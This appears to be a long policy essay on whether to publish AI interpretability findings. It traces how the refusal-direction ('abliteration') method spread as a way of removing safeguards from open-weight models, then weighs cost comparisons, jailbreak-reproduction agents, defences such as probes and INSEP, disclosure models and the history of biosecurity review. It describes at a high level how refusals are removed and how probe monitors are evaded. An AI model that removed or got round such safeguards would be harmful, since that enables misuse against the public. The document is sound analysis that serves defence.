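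Their paper later that year was a little more cautious. It acknowledged that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards, but said it would not "substantially alter the risk profile" of releasing a model's weights. The team released a working demonstration with the post and the code with the paper. They hoped the result would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and lead people to build stronger safeguards.

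The team also thought that 2024 models posed a fairly low risk of misuse, and that this could change as models improved. An estimate of harm per successful attack that was accurate in 2024 could therefore be much too low for the same method two years later.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* makes a similar argument about a new way of tracing how a model reaches an answer. The paper describes the threat of tampering with open-weight models as "already dominated by simpler weight-edit and fine-tuning attacks", a claim based on earlier studies rather than its own measurements.

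The claim is plausible, but the best-known simple weight edit, removing the refusal direction, came from interpretability research in 2024. That finding became part of the baseline against which the 2026 finding looks harmless, an example of how small increases in uplift can add up.

### How fine-tuning compares

Attackers could already remove a model's safeguards cheaply by fine-tuning it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of models with weakened safeguards, describes two earlier results. One team removed most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200, using technology available in 2024. Another fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 hand-picked examples in about an hour on a consumer graphics card, and the model then complied with nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused.

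The refusal edit costs less than $5 and saves up to $195 over fine-tuning on a model with 70 billion parameters, which would hardly matter to a criminal group. It also spares attackers the work of writing or finding harmful examples. But fine-tuning may have worked at least as well on Llama-2 models, where the edit succeeded 61 to 80% of the time without a system prompt. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests. On HarmBench, Arditi and colleagues compared the edit with attacks that change the prompt, but attackers who hold the weights have better options than those.

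More recent tests show that removing safeguards still works, though they provide less evidence about which method works best. The 20 modified models tested in the 2025 survey complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as ones with 70 billion.

In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, according to *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026). The original model scored about 90% on three tests of whether it refuses dangerous requests. After abliteration, it scored 3%, 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of ability.

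These large changes are measured against an untouched model, which no serious attacker with the weights would settle for, so they don't show uplift. Measuring uplift requires comparing an edited model with a fine-tuned copy of the same model on the same requests, and neither the survey's averages nor Anthropic's three scores provide that comparison.

Other evidence suggests that the gap would be small. CAISI, the US government centre that evaluates AI models, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, against jailbreaks and warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well the model resists jailbreak prompts. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) said that the best defences against fine-tuning withstand a few dozen steps of hostile training, or perhaps a couple of hundred. A step is one small update to the weights, so even a couple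 of hundred steps take little work.

Removing a model's refusals gives attackers no uplift on requests that the model already answers. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop software exploits as an agent.

OpenAI assumed that people would remove the safeguards from gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks before release and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than other models already available. Hundreds of abliterated versions followed. If a developer has already judged a model safe enough to release even after malicious fine-tuning, an easier way to make a similar version should not change that decision, though it might change how many people use the result. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba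 released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

Arditi and colleagues were therefore probably right that their method would make a skilled attacker only slightly more successful. They had much less evidence about how many other people would adopt it.

### How far models without safeguards have spread

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. By then, abliterated models outnumbered models on the site whose safeguards people had removed in other ways. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 abliterated models.

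Counts that include other methods are not directly comparable. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found 8,608 repositories, usually with one model each, but its search terms ranged from "uncensored" and "abliterated" to "roleplay". A month later, Casper put the number of models tuned to lack safeguards at about 7,000.

Download counts are better evidence of demand, but they do not measure the number of users. Hugging Face counts a download again when somebody sets up the same model on a new machine, and it shows no figures for some repositories. The survey found that the top 5% of providers accounted for more than 60% of downloads. More than half of the models it identified came in a file format designed for ordinary home computers.

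People without the hardware to run an uncensored model can now pay for access to one. In October 2025, the survey found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. By the end of August 2026, a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration was selling a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards, as Wright reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026). The company advertises AI that "doesn't say no". It is named after the refusal edit, but Wright describes its models as trained to accept requests that models usually refuse, so it may use fine-tuning as well or instead.

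Abliteration launched a cheaper version of its "unrestricted AI" in October. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, noted that in the same week researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. An attacker hurrying to exploit such flaws before websites fixed them would want a model that doesn't refuse, but the timing is not evidence that anyone used Abliteration's.

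*Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a January 2026 Reuters report by Vicens, described a study of thousands of servers running open models outside the major AI companies' security controls. The researchers found hundreds of cases in which the safeguards had been removed.

Much less is known about the resulting harm. When people run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot see what they ask it, so most of the evidence is anecdotal. Michigan Public described a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended an automated abliteration tool to somebody planning scam calls. The report also mentioned legitimate uses, such as security research and simulations of terrorist attacks for the police. This evidence is not enough to estimate how many of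 the thousands of models have contributed to a crime.

Each successful attack is probably becoming more harmful as open models improve. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a hosted model that OpenAI released in December 2025. An October 2026 CBS News report, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, said that China had embraced open-weight models and that researchers thought this was narrowing its gap in AI capability with the United States.

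### Whether the research caused the spread

At first sight, the case for blaming the research is fairly strong. Abliteration came directly from Arditi and colleagues' work, the number of abliterated models rose tenfold in about two years, and the technique overtook older ones. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards once took a senior employee at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do it.

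Schwartz was describing automated tools that other people built later. Alice found that one of them had become more popular since February 2026, almost two years after the original post. The original finding made such tools possible, but their developers opened the method to beginners.

Most users can download an altered model instead of making one. If a supplier spends $200 on fine-tuning and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is two cents per download. Editing the weights for $5 would lower that to a twentieth of a cent, a saving too small to matter. Downloads are concentrated among a few suppliers, who could probably have met much of the demand by fine-tuning. The cheaper method would then mainly have made altered models more varied and quicker to appear.

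Open-weight models and the software for running them at home also became more popular over the same period, so the number of uncensored models would have risen anyway. If abliteration merely replaced fine-tuning, the number of models uncensored by other methods should have grown more slowly after April 2024, while the total continued on its earlier trend. The existing counts cannot show whether this happened, because they use different search terms and most start too late.

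The research probably made the spread faster and wider, but it did not make it possible. "Marginally lowers the bar" fairly described the effect on people who already knew how to fine-tune a model, but understated it for people who did not. Later tools brought the method to many of them, and how much extra harm they have done is still unknown.

### How long withholding a finding would help

The benefit of withholding a finding depends on how soon somebody else would discover it. If publishing it would add 40 successful attacks a year and another team is six months behind, withholding it prevents about 20.

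Several teams were close to the refusal finding, and *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* lists some of the earlier work. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found directions that separated harmful requests from harmless ones and used one to make a model refuse more often, but they did not report using it to make a model refuse less. Rimsky and colleagues found a refusal direction that changed a model's answers to multiple-choice questions but failed to get past refusals in ordinary conversation. Belrose and colleagues erased other concepts, such as grammatical categories, from every layer of a model.

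The remaining step was to combine these ideas. The paper also cites work from around the same time by Wang and Shu, who got past refusals by adding a direction while the model ran, and by Li and colleagues, who did so by switching off selected neurons. Given how close these others were, my guess is that secrecy would probably have delayed the technique by months, or perhaps a year. An unusual finding that no one else was close to making could stay secret for much longer.

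Teams often take the milder precaution of publishing a method but withholding the code. AI agents have made this much less effective. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, built a system that turns published jailbreak papers into working code. They tried it on 30 attacks, and the new versions' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than those in the original papers. Gains and losses partly cancelled out in that average. The typical difference in either direction was 5.7 points, and results ranged from 16 points below the original to 20 points above. Each attack took 28.2 minutes on average.

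The system rebuilt eight of the attacks from their papers alone, without usable code from the original researchers. Its versions had an average success rate of 85.6%, compared with the reported 90.0%, so an attacker who had only the text would have lost an average of 4.4 percentage points.

A second test gave more support for withholding code. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, with and without the official code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% from the text alone. Without the code, success rates fell by about 5 points for the least affected attacks and by 49 for an elaborate one with many details that its paper left out. The researchers chose some of the five because the system had improved on the original results by an unusually large amount, so the sample was not random.

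Keeping code private can therefore still prevent others from using a complicated attack, at least for a while. It does little to prevent a simple one, such as removing a refusal direction. This conclusion is partly extrapolation, because Fang and colleagues tested only attacks that work through the prompt. They say their system lacked the additional software connections needed for attacks that use a model's internals. Building those connections is an engineering task, and there is no sign that it would be a lasting barrier.

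A team that wants to delay attackers significantly would have to withhold its method as well as its code. Even then, the delay may be shorter than it once was, because AI agents can now find weaknesses in models on their own.

### Comparing attackers with and without the finding

A randomised trial could replace much of this guesswork. Vaccaro and colleagues designed one for AI models, and it would need little change to measure the uplift from a paper. All participants would have web search, existing tools and the same amount of time to try to get past the same model's safeguards. Half, chosen at random, would also receive the unpublished finding.

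Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI alone, to check whether people contribute anything beyond passing on its answers. For an interpretability paper, researchers would give an AI agent the same task once with the paper and once without it. If the agent did equally well both times, withholding the paper would not stop anyone who could run the agent.

The task has to be safe but still predict how people would do on a dangerous one. The researchers could train a model to refuse a harmless subject, such as baking, and see who can still get a recipe from it. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that results on substitute tasks do not always carry over to real ones, so the researchers would first have to show that success at getting past one kind of refusal predicts success with others.

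Size is a bigger problem. Vaccaro and colleagues want safety trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 13 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

where *p* is the success rate without the finding and *q* is the rate with it. To detect the rise from 1% to 6% on the hosted model, each group would need about 345 people. To detect the rise from 90% to 92% on the open-weight model, each would need about 5,300, which is hardly practical.

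For open-weight models, a better measure would be how much time, money and skill an attack takes. A trial cannot directly measure how many attackers a finding would attract, but these results would help researchers estimate it. Before concluding that a finding is safe to publish, researchers should also have to show that any gain to attackers is below a limit set in advance, because a small trial may find no significant difference even when there is a real one.

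It is too late to run this trial on the refusal direction, because participants in the control group could find the method with a web search. A team with a new finding would have to run it before publication, under a confidentiality agreement. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep the plans for such trials in a secure registry and review them before anyone collects data. The participants should include both experts and beginners, with separate results for each, because a finding that let beginners succeed in an afternoon but did nothing for experts could look almost harmless in a combined average.

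## Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Uplift measures only how much a finding helps attackers. A finding that helps attackers may still reduce harm if it helps defenders more, and supporters of open publication expect this to be true of most interpretability research. So far, the evidence for their view is much better for hosted models than for open-weight ones.

### What decides the balance

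*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide whether publishing research increases or reduces its misuse. It considers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, so a result could still be worth publishing even if it slightly increased misuse.

A publication does little for attackers who would have discovered its contents themselves or learned them from one another, or for those who never read it or can't apply it. Some papers contain everything an attack needs, while others are useless without a lot of money and further expertise. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, since a description of a detector may help them avoid it.

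Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who these people are depends on what is released. A new idea helps experts who nearly had it themselves, code helps people who couldn't write it from the paper, and trained weights help people who can't afford the training.

Like attackers, defenders may already know about a problem or be unable to use the result. But they also need people to develop a working fix and a way to get it to everyone at risk. If the weakness is fundamental to the system, there may be no good fix. Detecting attacks is sometimes enough, if somebody can then stop or deter them. A fix that one organisation can apply for everyone spreads much faster than one that thousands of people have to adopt.

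Researchers often defend publication by saying that another team would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought a team should ignore this and ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. This changes the assessment of publishing the refusal direction, because several teams were close to finding it. One team's silence would probably have delayed its publication by only months, but silence from all of them might have delayed it for much longer. A team that can't influence the others has reason to care about the shorter delay, while a conference or funder that sets a rule for everyone should consider the longer one.

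### The warning about computer security

In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two critics, both master's students at Brown University, built and released their own version, and one of them argued that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

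Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides relied on facts about software that might not hold for AI. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Under those conditions, publishing after a short delay usually makes sense.

The same habit worked badly for locks. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called this irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world.

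Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make security worse in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. That reason applies less well to interpretability, because its findings mostly concern flaws in the models themselves. But if an open-weight model's refusal direction is known, anyone with a copy of the model can use it to disable refusals, and the developer can't patch that copy.

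Even in computer security, the benefits of disclosure are less certain than its common use suggests. Landolt and colleagues cite work by Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws had substantially improved software.

### Who holds the flawed copy

Most people who use abliterated models could not have found the refusal direction, and many could not have applied the paper either. They benefited because someone who could apply the paper, but could not have made the discovery, turned the finding into easy tools and ready-made models. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned that a paper published without code often leads to further work of this kind.

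Large AI companies are the defenders best able to use a published finding, but their own interpretability teams might have discovered it anyway. Smaller developers and businesses are more likely to learn something new from a paper, but they have fewer people who can turn it into a defence.

A company that hosts its model can act on a finding quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a process for reproducing each reported jailbreak, adding a countermeasure and testing again. Every user, including attackers, then gets the changed system.

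The developer of an open-weight model can strengthen the safeguards only in its next release. People who want to remove refusals already have copies of older releases and will not replace them with a better-protected one. This is the biggest difference from ordinary software security, where the owner of a vulnerable computer is usually the potential victim and so has good reason to install a fix.

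Hidden triggers are more like software flaws, because the person who downloads a tampered model is the victim. That person would want to run a detector, so publishing one can protect people even after the model has spread. The detector that Zeng and colleagues tested wrongly flagged nearly one clean model in ten, but users could get better versions through ordinary software updates. The case for publishing is therefore stronger for research on hidden triggers than for research on removing refusals, even though both concern open-weight models.

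### Defences against removing refusals

The refusal finding led to defences. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes one that trains a model to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over more of the answer. Abliteration cut the refusal rates of ordinary models by 70 to 80 percentage points, but models trained this way still refused more than 90% of the time. The training lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge by about one point.

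A newer defence targets the way attackers find the direction, which is to compare a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained models so that the two kinds of request look alike along that direction. They measured how far apart the two groups are with

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² ÷ (*v*₁ + *v*₂)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average readings for harmful and harmless requests, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances, which measure how widely the readings spread. Suppose the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1. Then *d* is 16 ÷ 2 = 8, and the direction is easy to find. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8, *d* falls to 0.08 and the attacker's comparison picks up very little. Training could also reduce *d* by destroying the model's ability to refuse, so the researchers rewarded the model for continuing to refuse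 and answer the same requests as before.

The team at J.P. Morgan Chase then compared INSEP with six published defences on eight open-weight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks. Four alter the weights, and one forces the model to continue from an opening that agrees to help. For each defence, they calculated

score = (1 − harm) × answer quality × knowledge kept

where each part runs from 0 to 1. Answer quality is the lowest of three measures: how often the model writes coherently, how often it answers the question, and how often it avoids refusing harmless requests. A model that is safe only because it produces nonsense therefore gets a low score.

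| Defence | What it does | Average score | Models on which it did worse than no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | Makes harmful and harmless requests look alike along the refusal direction | 0.80 | 0 of 8 |
| RR | Diverts the activations that harmful requests produce | 0.56 | 3 of 8 |
| ART | Trains the model to refuse even without the direction | 0.56 | 2 of 8 |
| LAT | Trains the model while disturbing its activations | 0.52 | 2 of 8 |
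| Booster | Prepares the model for harmful fine-tuning | 0.47 | 3 of 8 |
| None | – | 0.47 | – |
| ReFAT | Trains the model to refuse even without the direction | 0.39 | 5 of 8 |
| AMRA | Replaces the refusal signal with random substitutes | 0.38 | 4 of 7 |

Some of the losses were tiny, including all three for RR. But every earlier defence in the comparison failed to help on at least one model, and two were worse on average than no defence. LAT cut harm almost to zero on the smallest Llama model, but that model then refused 86% of harmless requests. AMRA also stopped most harmful answers on a Qwen model, but only about half of that model's answers were coherent.

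Even the paper that introduced AMRA, *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), reported fairly small gains. The method raised refusals after an attack by 2.16 points on one model and 14.70 on another, but it also made the second model less useful.

INSEP did much better in the same tests. Standard abliteration gave the unprotected Qwen model a harm score of 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.05 for the protected one. The most effective automated tool reached 0.85 on the unprotected model and 0.17 on the protected one. However, INSEP's inventors ran the comparison, and the prompts their simulated attackers used to find the direction mostly overlapped with INSEP's training data. The inventors also did not test an attacker who searches the protected model for a better direction.

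INSEP was not tested against fine-tuning either. This gap is more serious because attackers were already using fine-tuning before the refusal direction was published. At best, INSEP would take away the cheaper method that the finding gave attackers and leave them with fine-tuning.

Brugere and colleagues recognised that telling people which defences fail could help attackers choose targets. They published anyway, because secrecy would have left developers relying on defences that don't work. That was a good decision by Shevlane and Dafoe's standards, since an attacker who has the model's weights can find out that a defence fails by trying to break it.

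None of this protects anyone until developers build a working defence into the models they release. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent models from four open-weight families with their predecessors and finds that refusals are not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones. More than two years after the original finding, defenders still have only a promising prototype, though attackers already have tools that are easy to use.

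### Monitors that read activations

Defenders have gained more from probes, which several companies now use to watch for misuse of their hosted models. A probe adds little computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token, or short piece of text, while even a small separate model would need about 8 billion.

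A team at Anthropic built a system in which a probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a second classifier that uses more computing. The final decision combines both scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused about one request in 2,000, and it added 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous system did.

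Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get the protected model to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts. The four systems that Anthropic tested had 0.0187, 0.0089, 0.0088 and 0.0051 flaws per thousand attempts. Only the last system used a probe.

The final improvement could easily be luck. At the third system's rate, testers would have found between one and two flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is little evidence of improvement. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The testing conditions also changed between systems. The probe clearly made protection take much less compute, and there is no sign that it made protection worse, but the evidence that it made the model harder to attack is weak. Experts outside the bounty programme found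 ways past the third system that worked on many different questions, so the final one may also have flaws that the testers missed.

Google DeepMind has used probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones, while their chosen design missed 3%. That design missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while a Gemini model acting as the monitor missed 8.7%. But when another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the probe missed 42% and the Gemini monitor missed 21%.

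Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. Probes are therefore a good way to catch careless attackers and familiar tricks without much computation, but they are much less reliable against someone who keeps trying. If the model is on a hosted service, the company can at least see those repeated attempts.

In July 2026, OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of its GPT-5.6 models. The classifiers monitor the model on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI did not publish separate results for them, and its public account omits details that might help attackers.

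A developer that hosts its model can also choose a milder response than refusal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. False alarms then inconvenience honest users less, so the company can use a more sensitive monitor.

Publication helped these defences improve. Google researchers tested a probe design that Anthropic had published the year before. It caught 98% of the attacks in long prompts but also flagged nearly 14% of harmless long prompts. The Google researchers' own design cut those false alarms to about 1%, and they published it too. Neel Nanda worked on both this project and the refusal study, so the same line of research has produced a widely used attack and a widely used defence.

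The benefits go mainly to companies that run models themselves. *Exstill* (2026) points out that a probe needs access to a model's internals and separate training for each model, so a business that builds its product on another company's hosted model can't add one. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can add one that its customers can't remove. But a probe doesn't stop an attacker who runs a private copy of the model, because the attacker can leave it out.

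### Open-weight models that resist alteration

Developers can protect an open-weight model for long only if they make it hard to alter before releasing it. Training a model to keep its safeguards has not worked well so far. Casper estimated in 2025 that the best methods survive at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Unlearning is also unreliable, since Shone and Dunlap found much of the supposedly removed knowledge still in the weights.

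Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes much less. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences could withstand. Filtering did not weaken the models' other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker who can find the right documents may not need to retrain the model.

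Filtering training data works best when the danger comes from specialised knowledge that ordinary users rarely need. It would do little against scams, which require only fluent writing, or against hacking, which draws on the same skills as legitimate programming. It also has to happen before training, so it can't help with models that people have already downloaded.

Filtering did not come from interpretability research, which has mainly helped defenders by showing which safeguards are weak. Developers can act on that warning without the details of an attack.

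### What a formal model adds

Landolt and colleagues say that delaying publication of a software flaw protects people under three conditions. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the developer must fix it before they find it, and users must install the fix before attackers can work out the flaw from it. AI agents make all three conditions harder to meet because they find flaws more cheaply and turn fixes into attacks within hours.

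In their mathematical model of attack and defence, the damage an attacker can do in each round is

damage = *D* × (1 − *c*)

where *D* is the damage when nobody has the fix and *c* is the share of users who have installed it. Suppose *D* is 100 a week and another tenth of users install the fix each week. The damage falls to 90 after one week, 50 after five and zero after ten. On a hosted model, *c* can go from zero to one in a day. For the old copies of an open-weight model, it stays at zero, so the damage is still 100 a week however long the developer had to prepare.

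A head start can still help with an open-weight model that the developer has not yet released. The benefit depends on how much better the new model is, because attackers can keep using the old one if it is good enough.

Landolt and colleagues' reason for giving defenders a head start also counts against complete secrecy, because secrecy puts defenders no further ahead of attackers than a public release does. A team with a dangerous interpretability finding should therefore tell the affected developers if those developers can do something about it.

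The mathematical model depends on some strong assumptions. It assumes the defender can see everything the attacker has done so far, and a panel of language models estimated what each side can do. The model also describes software flaws, which have clearer fixes than an AI model's tendency to comply with disguised requests. It is more useful for showing why a delay works in one case and fails in another than for choosing how long to delay.

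### The record that would settle the question

Better evidence might resemble a study of software flaws by Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, in which AI agents tried to exploit and repair the same 209 known flaws. One system succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and another in 161 attacks and 175 repairs. An average over all systems would have hidden that the first succeeded more often at attack than at repair, while the second did the reverse.

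Heldt and colleagues also checked whether defences that stopped one attack would stop others. In a separate set of tests on software with unpublished flaws, another attack succeeded in 92 of the 524 cases (18%) where a defender had stopped the original one. This figure is only rough, because the tests were not independent and some covered unfinished repairs.

Interpretability has no comparable record. To build one, researchers could follow each important finding and note when:

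- the team told the affected developers;
- the finding became public;
- somebody released a tool that beginners could use;
- a defence appeared, and most of the models in use had it;
- an attacker first got past that defence.

Abliterated models multiplied within two years of the refusal direction's publication, while most of the defences that followed were unreliable. This partial evidence suggests that attackers have gained more than defenders from the finding, though nobody knows how much harm they have done with it. Probes appear to have helped defenders more than attackers, since large companies have deployed them and published improvements to one another's designs.

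Two examples can't show whether defenders generally gain more than attackers, particularly when people remember them because they were so successful. Researchers would also need to count findings that led to nothing and defences that failed. To tell whether publication caused the attacks and fixes that followed, they would need to compare findings that developers heard about first with similar ones that became public immediately, counting hosted and open-weight models separately.

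Companies that host models already have much of the relevant information. OpenAI, for example, could publish how many jailbreaks people report, how long each fix takes and how often a variation gets past the fix, without describing the jailbreaks themselves. For open-weight models, Hugging Face could report how quickly downloads move from older models to better-protected ones. If fixes usually reach most users before easy attack tools appear, publishing after a short delay is a sensible default. If the tools usually come first and people keep using the old copies, teams should withhold the details for much longer.

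## How biosecurity review was built and what it decided, 2001 to 2026

Interpretability researchers have only a few years' experience of deciding which findings to withhold. Biologists have argued over such decisions since 2001, and the results are cited both by people who want more openness in AI research and by those who want less. Reviewers at first looked mostly at finished papers, but later they looked at proposals before the experiments were funded. In July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for some kinds of experiment.

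### Mousepox, anthrax and polio

In early 2001, researchers in Canberra reported that they had accidentally made a deadlier form of mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice. They had altered the virus to make mice infertile and so control mouse plagues, but it killed mice that normally survive mousepox, including some they had vaccinated. Other scientists worried that a similar change might defeat the smallpox vaccine. A review of the plans might well have approved them, because nobody had intended to make anything dangerous. Once the danger was clear, the only decision left was whether to publish, and no official body was responsible for making it.

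In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted specialist who already had the material and the skill, so no rule about publishing would have stopped him.

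Congress responded mainly by controlling access to select agents, an official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories that held any of them had to register, and the people who handled them had to pass background checks. Breaking these rules could lead to prison.

In 2002, a team at Stony Brook University in New York showed that controls on samples were not enough by building working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using DNA ordered by post. In February 2003, the editors of leading journals, including Science and Nature, agreed that they would sometimes have to change or reject a paper because its potential harm outweighed its benefits. But each editor controlled only one journal and could act only after the experiment was over.

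### Seven experiments of concern and a new board

A National Research Council committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, proposed a way to catch such work earlier. Its 2004 report, the one that introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma", listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern". These were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
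- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe dangerous;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species it can infect;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- help somebody turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon.

Universities already had biosafety committees that reviewed genetic engineering. Fink's committee wanted them to review these experiments too, before they began, and to send hard cases to a national body. A presidential directive from 1985 left basic research unrestricted unless the government classified it. For unclassified research, the committee preferred to leave publication decisions to researchers and editors rather than the government.

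Officials did not make this review compulsory, but in 2004 they accepted the committee's proposal for an expert board and founded the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). It had up to 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, public health, law and national security. The board could give general advice and, when officials asked, examine a particular paper, but it could not order researchers or journals to do anything.

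The board's first important case came in 2005, when scientists rebuilt the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. The journal Science had already accepted the paper when health officials asked the board to review it. The members voted unanimously for publication and asked for an added passage on why the work mattered for public health.

In 2007, the board proposed that researchers check their own projects for dual-use research of concern, and that a committee at their institution review anything they flagged. The government had not made this a rule by 2011, when the board received two papers on bird flu.

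### The bird-flu papers

The bird flu virus H5N1 rarely infects people. By the end of 2011, the World Health Organization (WHO) knew of fewer than 600 human cases, about 60% of them fatal. The true death rate was probably lower, because doctors tend to miss mild cases. The virus did not spread easily between people, and scientists disagreed about whether it ever could.

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a virus, derived at least partly from H5N1, that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Both teams argued that their results showed that a natural pandemic was more plausible than many had thought, and that health officials could watch for similar changes in wild viruses. Critics feared that somebody would copy the work, or that a virus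 would escape from a laboratory.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Reviewers had judged the projects' scientific merit and laboratory safety, but nobody had been required to ask whether the results would be safe to publish. Fouchier sent his paper to Science and Kawaoka sent his to Nature. The government asked the NSABB for advice only after that, in the autumn of 2011.

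The board's members unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The government accepted this advice, which was not legally binding, and made it public on 20 December. The editors of both journals were willing to follow it if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

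#### Why selective sharing failed

Finding a way to do this was harder than the board had expected. Flu monitoring depends on laboratories all over the world, so hundreds of people might have had a good reason to see the details. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, in countries with no common system of vetting, and anyone given access could have leaked the papers.

American law made this even harder. Export controls mostly exempt basic research because scientists publish it openly. Withheld details would have lost that exemption, and sending them to a foreign colleague might have required a licence. If a federal agency had held the full papers, the public could also have requested them under freedom-of-information law. Classifying the work would have kept it from many of the people who needed it, and the US government could not classify the notes of a team in Rotterdam.

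There was also a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of argument, WHO's member countries had agreed on terms for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of studying them. Countries that had supplied samples could reasonably object if Americans decided who could read the results.

WHO brought 22 people together in Geneva in February 2012, including both lead researchers and the journals' representatives. They concluded that nobody could set up a sharing scheme quickly enough, and that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better. Many of them were flu specialists, who had more to gain from the research than most people.

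#### The reversal

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Its members read revised versions of the papers, questioned both researchers and heard a secret intelligence briefing. This time they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's.

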